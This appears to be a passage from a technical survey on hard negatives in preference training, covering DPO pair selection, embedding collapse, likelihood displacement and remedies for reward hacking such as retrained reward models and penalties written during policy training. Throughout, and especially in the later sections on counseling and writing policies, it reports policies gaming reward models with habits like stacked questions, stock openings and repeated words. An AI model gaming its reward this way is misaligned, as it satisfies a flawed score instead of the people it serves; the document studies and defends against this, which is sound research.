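Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied hardness more systematically. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. They picked seven responses per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and the five closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, where μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. This gives 21 possible pairs. They trained four Llama and Mistral models with DPO on each kind of pair, producing 84 policies.

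The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | μ − 2σ | 48.2% |
| Highest score | Lowest score | about 45% |
| μ + 2σ | μ + σ | 34.6% |

The hardest negatives did worst by a wide margin. The easiest, which paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, reached the lowest training loss but not the highest win rate, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting. No policy ended up worse than its starting model.

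The paper attributes the poor result for close pairs to the policy's difficulty in telling such similar responses apart. Wrong labels could also contribute, because the reward model's scores alone decided which response was better. In the earlier example, where quality and error each account for half the variance in scores, a response at μ + σ is really better than one at μ + 2σ about 24% of the time, whereas a response at μ − 2σ is better than one at μ + 2σ only 0.2% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of similarity between responses.

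The exact position of the best negative is also less certain than it looks. Xiao and colleagues' practical recipe chooses the highest-scoring of all the samples and rejects the lowest-scoring of five random ones. That rejected response is meant to approximate μ − 2σ, but if scores are normally distributed, it lies only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average. With 400 samples per prompt, the recipe still reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the highest and lowest scores. But the standard recipe with just five samples had reached 48.2% in earlier work, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the harm of extreme negatives.

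### Pairs that are too difficult

Gao, Li and colleagues measured a preference pair's difficulty by how well a model trained on other pairs could predict its label. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and computed each model's loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. Models learned the high-loss pairs last, and the order in which they learned pairs was largely consistent across training runs.

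They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. Models trained only on the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs did better than models trained on all of them. Sorting the easier pairs by difficulty gave about the same result as shuffling them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the harder pairs. Their full method, Selective DPO, trains on the easier half of the UltraFeedback pairs, in order of difficulty. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

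| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. Among Qwen models trained on the smaller dataset, the share of the data that worked best rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Gao, Li and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity and are not necessarily mislabelled.

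Their main test of that second claim is weak. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still fell. But reversing labels corrects the wrong ones and spoils the right ones, so performance would fall even if a large minority of those pairs were mislabelled. They also examined the three hardest pairs for one model and judged two to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for punctuation, and the chosen response added a long essay about a ferry route while the rejected one only punctuated the text.

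Dropping difficult pairs also had drawbacks. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the Mistral model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter often discarding mathematics problems and to the model often giving correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Selective DPO also favored longer responses. This matters for reward hacking because a filter that keeps whatever a model learns easily may discard the pairs that would correct a bias such as a preference for length.

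### Curricula

A curriculum orders training examples from easy to difficult. Gao, Li and colleagues describe mixed results for curricula in preference training. The 2024 method Curry-DPO improved performance, but it also used several pairs per prompt and updated its reference model between stages. Another 2024 study sorted pairs by prompt length and by a measure based on the model's attention, and found no clear benefit.

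In Gao, Li and colleagues' experiments, performance rose while the model trained on easy pairs and fell once it reached the most difficult ones. Changing the learning rate did not prevent the fall, and neither did mixing random pairs into every batch so that the model kept seeing easy examples. A curriculum that ends with the hardest pairs may also end with the ones most often mislabelled, leaving no later training to undo the damage.

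### Near misses for small models

The studies so far measured hardness with a model's scores or losses. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) instead used a mathematics checker with access to a reference solution. The checker gives each solution six error scores, covering the final answer, logical consistency, symbolic errors, overlap in meaning with the reference, missing steps and step order. A weighted sum of these gives a "wrongness" score between 0 and 1.

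They started from about 600,000 solutions and removed those that were empty, trivially correct or hopelessly wrong. From the remaining 280,000 they built about 10,000 preference pairs, using rejected solutions with a wrongness score of 0.3 to 0.7 and at least one clear flaw in structure or logic. This again selects negatives from a middle range, but by wrongness instead of similarity. A wrong final answer adds only 0.25 to the score, so a solution with no other flaw would fall just below the range.

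In one example from Lu and colleagues, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the total as $10.80 but then subtracts the full price of $12 from $20, and gets $8.00 in change instead of $9.20. Its wrongness is 0.37, calculated from the six scores they list for it.

The table compares DPO on these pairs with DPO on randomly chosen pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. All three models have 1.5 billion parameters.

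| Model | MATH, random pairs | MATH, hard negatives | GSM8K, random pairs | GSM8K, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 54.5% | 57.2% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| The authors' own fine-tuned version | 64.1% | 67.1% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 75.3% | 77.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

Hard negatives raised scores by 1.6 to 3.0 points in every case, while random pairs slightly lowered all three models' MATH scores compared with no DPO. Unlike in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the checker could compare solutions with a reference, so fewer of the hard negatives were likely to be good answers.

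We can't credit all the gains to selection, because Lu and colleagues also weighted each pair individually. Their selection method favors mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, but their weighting gives more influence to solutions with low confidence. They kept the weights between 0.5 and 2, which limits the effect of the weighting.

### What carries over to a reward model

All of these preference experiments trained a policy, and the best pairs for a policy can be useless for training the reward model that scored them. Suppose one standard deviation of score is one point. The pair of μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ then has a gap of 4 points and a weight w of only 0.02, because the reward model already ranks it correctly and confidently, so training on it would change almost nothing. If the reward model has a flaw, its scores will also produce the wrong labels. On the train question, choosing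 the highest-scoring response and rejecting the lowest gives "C over D", which trains the policy toward the false positive.

Leaving out difficult pairs carries a similar risk. By the old reward model's loss, "A over C" is the most difficult correct pair in the example, so the filter would remove it first. Gao, Li and colleagues' measure is safer because it uses models trained on the other half of the data. Those models can learn to recognize an exploit that appears in many mined pairs, and its corrections will then no longer look difficult. Corrections for a rare exploit would still look difficult, and the filter could remove them.

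The finding about model size might carry over to reward models, since a larger one can presumably learn finer distinctions. But a reward model only has to recognize a bad answer, not write a better one as a policy must, so it might be able to handle pairs that are too difficult for a policy of the same size.

There is some direct evidence on reward models from a related technique. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, subtracted a margin m from the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss:

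loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m ).

They had GPT-4 rate how much better each chosen response was and set the margin accordingly. This raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the Anthropic test data and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled.

A margin can also reduce how much hard pairs dominate training. Without one, "A over C" has about 15 times the weight of "A over D". With a margin of 2 on both pairs, the weights are 0.95 and 0.27, a ratio of 3.5. Margins could therefore keep a small set of mined pairs from outweighing ordinary data. Qin and colleagues kept their rule fixed throughout training and did not test whether it reduced reward hacking.

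No published experiment appears to have tested a hardness schedule on a reward model's own false positives. RRM and Crome select pairs that a reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence, but they do so once, before training. Adv-RM's experiments varied the number of mined pairs, not their difficulty. The closest result is from Li and colleagues' single run on Omni-Judge with the ten strings that most often caused false positives. That run left the judge accepting almost everything, and it did not test the effect of order.

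Until someone runs that experiment, checking the labels deserves more effort than designing a schedule. The order of the negatives made little difference in experiments by Robinson and colleagues and by Gao, Li and colleagues, but whether the hardest negatives help at all can depend on how reliable the labels are.

A direct test would train several reward models on the same checked set of mined pairs, changing only the order or weight of the pairs. Researchers would then optimize a policy against each reward model and record when the gold score begins to fall. At Adv-RM's figures of 32 GPU hours per reward model and 192 per policy, three schedules with three runs each would take about 2,000 GPU hours, three times as much compute as Adv-RM.

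## Collapse in embedding training and in preference training

Schroff and colleagues kept the hardest negatives out of FaceNet's training partly because they can make a model collapse. In embedding research, collapse means that the model maps every input to the same point. Researchers also use the word for several failures in preference training, only some of which have the same cause.

### How the hardest negatives lead to a single point

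The triplet loss compares an anchor image a with a positive image p of the same person and a negative image n of somebody else. If d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is the margin, it is

loss = max( 0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α ).

When every image maps to the same point, both distances in each triplet are zero, so the loss is α per triplet. Suppose α is 0.2 and an anchor has a positive at a squared distance of 0.8, one negative at 0.5 and nine more at 1.2. Shrinking the embedding multiplies all these distances by the same factor.

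| Factor | Loss with the hardest negative | Average loss over all ten negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| 0 (collapse) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the loss uses only the hardest negative, it keeps falling until the embedding has collapsed, whereas collapse quadruples the loss when all ten negatives are included.

Collapse is still not the best solution, because an embedding that separates everybody by the margin has a loss of zero. Robinson and colleagues proved a similar result for the contrastive loss on a sphere. If all the negatives really come from other classes, the best embedding under the hardest possible negatives gives each class its own point and spreads the points as far apart as possible. Training can nevertheless collapse before it reaches the best solution. With squared distances, the gradients shrink along with the distances, so nothing pushes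 the points apart once they coincide.

Wrong labels can make collapse the solution with the lowest average loss. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) cites a proof by Levi and colleagues that this happens with the triplet loss when labels are random. Positives are then as far from the anchor as negatives on average, so d(a, p) − d(a, n) averages zero. The loss is never smaller than that difference plus the margin α, so its average can't fall below α. A collapsed model reaches this minimum because it gives every input the same embedding, which makes both distances zero.

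Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, measured the effect of hard mining on matching pictures of the same pedestrian. The table gives mean average precision, which is high when pictures of the right person rank first.

| Choice of triplets | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
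| Hard ones mined across the dataset | 16.6 | 61.4 | 32.0 | 41.5 |
| Hardest within each batch of 128 images | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 63.8 |

Mining hard examples across the dataset worked well at one margin, but training got stuck at two others. Choosing the hardest examples within a small batch worked at every margin, because the hardest of 128 images is usually only moderately hard. *Mathematical Justification* describes an earlier finding that hard mining collapses again when batches contain thousands of images.

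Training first pulls all the embeddings toward a common center, and they then have to move past each other to join the right groups. Training logs showed that the stuck runs never got past this stage. Hermans and colleagues warn that the loss alone is a poor measure of progress, because a model that solves some hard cases immediately receives new ones. They recommend also tracking the distances between embeddings. The same warning applies to repeated rounds of mining for a reward model, where the loss on freshly mined pairs can stay constant even as the model improves.

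### Why the points fail to separate

*Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) gives two explanations, one of which is noise. The gradient pushes a negative along the line between it and the anchor, and when the two are very close, small random errors in their positions determine the direction of that line. With noise of 0.3 at right angles to the true line, 96% of the push goes in the right direction when the two are 1 apart, but only 32% does when they are 0.1 apart.

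The other explanation is that the gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the distance. A positive at distance 1 then pulls ten times as hard as a negative at distance 0.1 pushes, so the points gather together. Using plain distances makes both forces equally strong. Hermans and colleagues noticed fewer collapses with them, though they did not run a side-by-side comparison.

Wu and colleagues' main remedy was to sample negatives evenly across the range of distances, leaving out the noisiest ones. On a set of product photographs, the top result was correct in 53.4% of searches with this sampling, up from 49.7% with semi-hard negatives. Using plain distances raised this to 54.5%, and a new loss with a learned boundary between positive and negative pairs raised it to 61.7%. The new loss reached 61.0% even with semi-hard negatives, so it mattered more here than the sampling.

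Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) found two further causes in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*. One occurs in the many models that rescale each embedding to length 1. The gradient step subtracts a multiple of the anchor from the negative. If the two already point in nearly the same direction, this mostly shortens the negative, and rescaling then restores its length, which cancels most of the step.

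They call the second cause *entanglement*. The model computes all embeddings with the same parameters, so a change that moves the anchor toward the positive also moves a negative that looks like the anchor. Suppose that, without entanglement, a step would raise the anchor's similarity to the positive by 0.10 and lower its similarity to the negative by 0.02. If half of each change carries over to the other pair, the similarity to the negative rises by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. In their experiments, training on the hardest negatives pushed all three images of a triplet together, as their analysis predicts.

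When the negative is closer than the positive, their remedy stops pulling the positive in and only pushes the negative away. This change to the loss made the hardest negatives useful for training. On a set of hotel photographs, where hard triplets remained common throughout training, it raised the share of correct top results to 29.2%, from 18.8% with semi-hard selection. On four other datasets, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points.

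### Losing dimensions

An embedding can also fail while its points remain distinct. *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studies *dimensional collapse*, in which the class centers vary along only some of the available dimensions. Spacing 100 classes equally takes 99 dimensions, so an embedding that effectively uses fewer has to place some classes too close together.

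(Jiang and colleagues also discuss *neural collapse*, which despite its name is the ideal outcome. Each class shrinks to a point of its own, and the points are equally far apart.)

Hard negatives reduce dimensional collapse. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the lowest possible loss was 0.3105. Training with random negatives stalled at 0.3384, while moderately hard negatives reached 0.3106 and very hard ones reached 0.3222. Moderate hardness also raised classification accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. The experiments used class labels to choose the positives, and the benefit depended on limiting the length of the embeddings. On an artificial dataset with three classes, random negatives reached the best arrangement when labels determined the positives. Without labels, hard negatives made the arrangement worse.

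Hard negatives can therefore cause embeddings to collapse to a single point, but can also prevent them from losing dimensions. A mining method that avoids hard examples altogether protects against collapse to a point but may allow the loss of dimensions.

### Why a reward model does not collapse the same way

The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent collapse by itself. Xuan and colleagues derived entanglement for this loss, with the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative as the two scores. Similarity reaches its maximum when two embeddings coincide, and its gradient vanishes there. A reward model computes its scores differently. It typically turns a response into a list of numbers h and multiplies them by a list of weights θ, so the score r = θ · h has no such maximum.

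If a reward model gives every response the same score, the loss on each pair is log 2, or about 0.69. The mined pair "A over C" starts with a loss of 1.31, so moving toward equal scores lowers its loss, just as shrinking the embedding did. But when the scores are equal, the weight w is still 0.5, half its maximum, so training continues until A scores higher than C. At a gap of 1 point, the loss is 0.31.

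Equal scores are the best solution only when the labels carry no information, for example when half of them are flipped at random. Collapse becomes the best solution to the triplet loss under the same condition. Checking the labels is therefore the main way to protect a reward model from this failure.

Near-identical responses cause a different problem. Suppose only θ changes during training. A step with learning rate η then widens the gap between the two scores by

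η · w · |h⁺ − h⁻|².

If h⁺ and h⁻ are 0.1 apart instead of 1, the score gap grows only 1% as fast, and noise from other pairs can easily hide the change. Scoring such close responses 2 points apart also requires a weight of 20 along the direction in which they differ, so another response that differs by 1 in that direction would gain or lose 20 points. Training on near misses can help a reward model learn fine distinctions, but fitting them too closely makes its other scores unstable.

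### Rejecting too much

As with "A over C", mined negatives that share a feature such as length can teach a reward model to penalize that feature everywhere. Suppose the ordinary data contain 200 pairs with one long and one short response, and the long one wins in 120 of them. A reward model that considers only length learns a bonus of log(120/80) = 0.41 for long responses. Adding 100 mined pairs in which a long false positive loses to a short answer changes the bonus to log(120/180) = −0.41, a penalty that also applies to good long answers. If the chosen responses in the mined pairs were also long, the bonus would stay at 0.41.

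A reward model trained on pairs can't learn to reject everything, because lowering all the scores by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. But a judge that labels one response at a time can learn to call every response bad. If 90% of its training examples are bad, always predicting a 90% chance of "bad" gives a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. Balancing good and bad examples removes this advantage. APRM and the hardened judges were both trained on balanced data.

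Some results described earlier may reflect these failures. Omni-Judge began rejecting some correct answers after training on only five strings, and Pathmanathan and Huang's reward model did little better than guessing after further training on the new pairs alone. Accuracy doesn't show whether that reward model had learned to penalize a shared feature, forgotten its earlier training, or learned from wrong labels. Measuring the spread of its scores for ordinary responses, and which features those scores depended on, would help separate these explanations.

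### Likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO trains a policy, whose probabilities must add up to 1, but the DPO loss depends only on the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*.

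Suppose a policy starts with a log-probability of −20 for the chosen response and −21 for the rejected one, and training lowers them to −30 and −40. The gap between them grows from 1 to 10. With β = 0.1, that increase of 9 lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to −log σ(0.9) = 0.34, so training appears to be going well. Yet the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before, and the rejected one about 180 million times less likely.

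A drop in the chosen response's probability can be harmless. In the exact solution for policy training, even a good response loses probability if better ones gain enough. The exact wording of a long response also has a tiny probability already. Displacement is harmful when similar good responses also become less likely and worse ones gain the lost probability.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, observed displacement in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it for 100 epochs on 1% of a preference dataset, which is far more repetition than usual. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell, so the lost probability must have gone to responses outside the training pairs.

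Similar responses make displacement more likely. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which changing the parameters would raise them fastest. DPO moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so for a small step the changes are proportional to

chosen: |g⁺|² − g⁺ · g⁻

rejected: g⁺ · g⁻ − |g⁻|².

Suppose g⁺ has length 1 and g⁻ has length 2. The cosine measures how closely their directions agree.

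| Cosine between the gradients | Change for the chosen response | Change for the rejected response | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.6 | −3.6 | +4.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | +1.4 |

When the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the larger one, pushing the rejected response down also pushes the chosen one down, which is entanglement in reverse. The rejected response often has the larger gradient because unlikely words produce larger gradients. At the output layer, the size of a word's gradient is 2(1 − p), where p is the word's probability, so a word with a 10% probability has a gradient of size 1.8 and one with a 90% probability has a gradient of size 0.2. Developers often fine-tune a policy on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses more likely and their gradients smaller.

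A reward model has a milder version of this problem. Training on "A over C" could lower A's score from 2.0 to 0 and C's from 3.0 to −1.0. The loss would fall from 1.31 to 0.31, but A would now rank below B, which was not in the pair and still scores 0.5. Training on comparisons among several responses to the same prompt reduces this risk.

### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering the probability of an unlikely rejected word mainly raises the probability of the word that was already most likely. The gradient step lowers the rejected word's logit, the raw score the model converts into a probability, and raises every other word's logit in proportion to its current probability. The table shows one such step, with a learning rate of 1, for a choice among four words.

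| Word | Before | After pushing down word 4 | After pushing down word 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82% | 61% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 6% |

When the rejected word is word 4, words 2 and 3 also lose probability, although training doesn't push them down directly. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. If DPO's chosen word competed at the same position, the upward push on it would cancel this effect on the other words. But once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their later words follow different text, so the two pushes no longer cancel at each position.

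In the last column, the rejected word is the policy's most likely word, and all the alternatives gain probability. Fresh mined negatives have this advantage because they are responses the current policy is likely to write. The advantage disappears if training keeps lowering a response's probability after it has become rare, so engineers should refresh mined negatives for DPO or limit how far training can lower each one's probability.

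### Remedies for displacement

Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability with the mixture

λ · π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) · π₀(y⁻ | x),

which can't fall below a share 1 − λ of the starting value. In the example with log-probabilities of −20 and −21 moving to −30 and −40, setting λ to 0.5 makes the loss rise from 0.69 to 1.26 instead of falling to 0.34. If training on a single pair always lowers this loss, the chosen response keeps at least half its starting probability. Cho and colleagues did not extend that guarantee to several pairs per prompt.

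They compared it with two older remedies. DPO-Positive penalizes the policy when the chosen response becomes less likely than at the start. The other adds ordinary training on the chosen response. With common settings, this term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and in Cho and colleagues' long training run it drove that response's probability toward 100%. The table gives scores on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow checkable instructions, and on GSM8K.

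| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO plus training on the chosen response | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first in each column, but every score is from a single run and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so the gains of 1.5 to 1.9 points on IFEval could partly be due to chance.

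Bounding the loss may also make it harder to remove an exploit. With λ at 0.5, the push on the rejected response, relative to the push on the chosen one, starts at half of DPO's strength. It drops to 9% once the rejected response is ten times less likely than at the start. A tenfold reduction is enough for a rare mistake, but an exploit that began with a probability of 68% would still appear in about 7% of responses.

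*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each token (a word or part of a word) in the rejected response. Most of a rejected response is often fine. Response C, for example, may state the departure time correctly before giving the wrong arrival time, and DPO penalizes both. GAW-PO compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response and with the average gradient of all chosen responses. The more closely a token's gradient agrees with either, the less GAW-PO penalizes it. The weights range from 0.27 to 0.73, whereas DPO uses 1 for every token.

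Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on about 209,000 pairs. Averaged over 11 benchmarks and three runs, GAW-PO scored 41.99, DPO scored 41.02, and the best competing method scored 41.34. GAW-PO did worse than DPO on some benchmarks, including a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 29.8 and DPO scored 33.3.

The difference was much larger at lower β, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. DPO did best at β = 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse than GAW-PO's, so the improvement did not come only from weaker penalties. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, more than the 40 needed for a training run, although later runs on the same data can reuse them. Determining how much of the benefit came from reducing displacement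 would require comparing the probabilities of chosen responses, because benchmark scores don't measure displacement.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) penalizes the answer that the starting model produces by always picking its most likely next word, since squeezing could make that answer more likely. The penalty applies only while the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4%, and a Gemma model's from 66.9% to 78.2%. However, the method does not check whether the penalized answer is good, so it can create mislabelled negatives of its own. Sun leaves open how to tell which of these answers deserve a penalty.

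One can also filter out pairs whose responses are too similar, a remedy that Dutulescu and colleagues attribute to Razin and colleagues. But this removes near misses, which improved small models' performance in mathematics in Lu and colleagues' experiments. GAW-PO keeps those pairs and reduces the penalty on what the two responses share.

### Which failures are related

Entanglement in embeddings and likelihood displacement in DPO both occur because one set of parameters controls two similar items, so an update meant to separate them moves them together. Near-identical pairs are difficult for a reward model for much the same reason, but the result is slow learning, because its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Remedies that reduce updates to shared features may therefore carry over from one setting to another. Xuan and colleagues' loss and GAW-PO suggest this, since both remove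 or weaken the part of an update that moves the wrong item.

Contradictory labels can cause embeddings to collapse, and they can also cause a reward model to give every response the same score. No change to the loss can recover information that the labels don't contain.

Dimensional collapse has only a loose parallel in reward models. An embedding model can separate easy negatives using only a few dimensions, and a reward model may similarly be able to rank easy preference pairs using only a few features, such as length. When a reward model rejects everything, the cause is unbalanced training data and has little to do with distances between embeddings.

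A policy can collapse into empty responses because a judge accepts them. This shares only a name with collapse in embedding training, because the policy has learned exactly what the judge rewarded. Better negatives therefore help only if they correct the judge.

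## New exploits after retraining, and penalties during policy training

Correcting a reward model's known false positives has limited use if the policy then finds new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this on a policy that writes a counselor's replies to patients.

The reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on the judgments of clinical psychologists. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy then trained against it for 200 steps. The gold score came from MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy counsels simulated patients for ten turns and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6. The gold score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step, while the reward model's score kept rising.

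During another training run, Baldo and colleagues had compiled a list of 20 behaviors that the reward model seemed to favor, such as asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, and lecturing on why a technique works. They used the list to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. In each pair, the rejected response showed at least one listed behavior. The chosen response, to the same prompt, showed none and scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model.

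They added these pairs to the original 30,000 and retrained. Accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the gold score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

A second list, compiled during training against the new reward model, has 15 behaviors, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. The new ones include giving the patient detailed orders and asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it. But "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both lists, and long restatements and menus of options reappear under slightly different names.

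The second list also includes one-word goodbyes such as "Night." Most of the behaviors on the first list make a reply longer, so the rejected responses were probably longer than the chosen ones on average. Training a reward model on such pairs can make it overrate short replies. Baldo and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

### How closely this tests mined negatives

The rejected responses were selected for showing a listed behavior, regardless of their score, whereas mining selects high-scoring responses. Many of the rejected responses may already have scored below the chosen ones, which came from the top quarter. Such pairs have little weight in training, so the reward model may have changed much less than one would expect from 15,000 pairs.

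The labels are uncertain too. A language model decided whether each behavior was present, but the selection did not include a check that the rejected reply was worse overall. Baldo and colleagues point out that some of these behaviors are harmless in a single reply. Opening with "Okay", for example, becomes a problem only when most replies do it. A reward model that scores one reply at a time has no information about how common an opening has become, so it can only learn to mark down "Okay" in every reply, even where it does no harm.

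The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether retraining removed the old biases, because the test set contains ordinary comparisons. The return of stacked questions suggests that at least one bias survived. The experiment is good evidence that adding thousands of examples of known exploits doesn't reliably stop hacking, but weaker evidence about training on carefully checked pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

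### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, an alternative from Baldo and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for recurring flaws that training is currently reinforcing. It can then add one penalty, written as a description that a judge can check against a single response. Each penalty needs examples from at least two prompts, and a second pass rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones.

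A smaller judge then checks every response against all the active penalties. The reward becomes

r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that the response triggers).

A penalty is retired when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

On the train question, Response C might trigger three penalties of 0.5 each, one of them for dismissing an answer without checking it. That would lower its score from 3.0 to 1.5, below the 2.0 of the correct Response A. With these scores, repeating the earlier policy optimization with β = 1 gives A a probability of 53% instead of 25%, and C 32% instead of 68%. A single penalty would lower C's score only to 2.5, which would still be the highest.

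Baldo and colleagues also tested the method on creative writing, with a different reward model and a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. The table shows each run's best gold score and the averages over steps 150 to 200.

| Training | Best gold score | Gold score, steps 150–200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
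| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The penalties raised the peak as well as slowing the decline. With Adv-RM, by contrast, the best gold score improved only slightly.

The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, which could favor the method. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points near the end of training, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. About half of the gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66. That criterion measures whether replies avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure, and the penalties target much the same habits, so some of that gain is unsurprising. The other four criteria also improved, by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

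Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost all the stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, "Okay" at first spread just as quickly, and it stopped spreading only once a penalty covered it.

This delay is built into the method, because a habit has to be visible in the sample before anyone can penalize it. In a sample of 32 responses, a habit that occurs in 10% of responses has about an 84% chance of appearing at least twice, but one that occurs in 1% has only a 4% chance, so a rare but serious exploit could go unnoticed for many steps.

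Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply in context, because having the earlier replies might help it detect repetition. The gold score still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits appeared. Penalties helped, as they did with the retrained reward model.

Dynalize avoids retraining the reward model and restarting the policy, but the judge has to check every response, which means 102,400 checks in a run of 200 steps with 512 responses each. The reward model also keeps its flaws, so anyone who later uses it for another purpose, such as best-of-n sampling, needs the penalties as well.

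### Why Adv-RM's attack stopped working

Adv-RM seems to be evidence to the contrary, since its attack no longer succeeded after two rounds of retraining. But other kinds of search might still succeed. When Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies against the corrected reward model, training stayed stable for longer, but not indefinitely, which is consistent with a policy eventually starting to hack again.

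The two experiments also corrected different errors. Adv-RM's attacker found gibberish, missing punctuation and repeated prompts, which make almost any response worse, so preference pairs represent them well. Many of the counseling habits do harm mainly through repetition across responses, which a comparison of two single responses doesn't show.

Adv-RM would probably have missed those habits. Its attacker gets the most reward when a second reward model gives the response a low score, and a second model trained on the same psychologists' judgments would probably also score those habits highly. But Adv-RM's pairs were better suited to correction, because every rejected response outscored the chosen one and raters confirmed most of the attacks they examined. About 1,000 such pairs worked best, so the 15,000 added pairs may also have been too many, although the right number depends on how varied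 the pairs are.

### Four rounds with fresh labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied what happens over more rounds. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy against a reward model of human preferences.) In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

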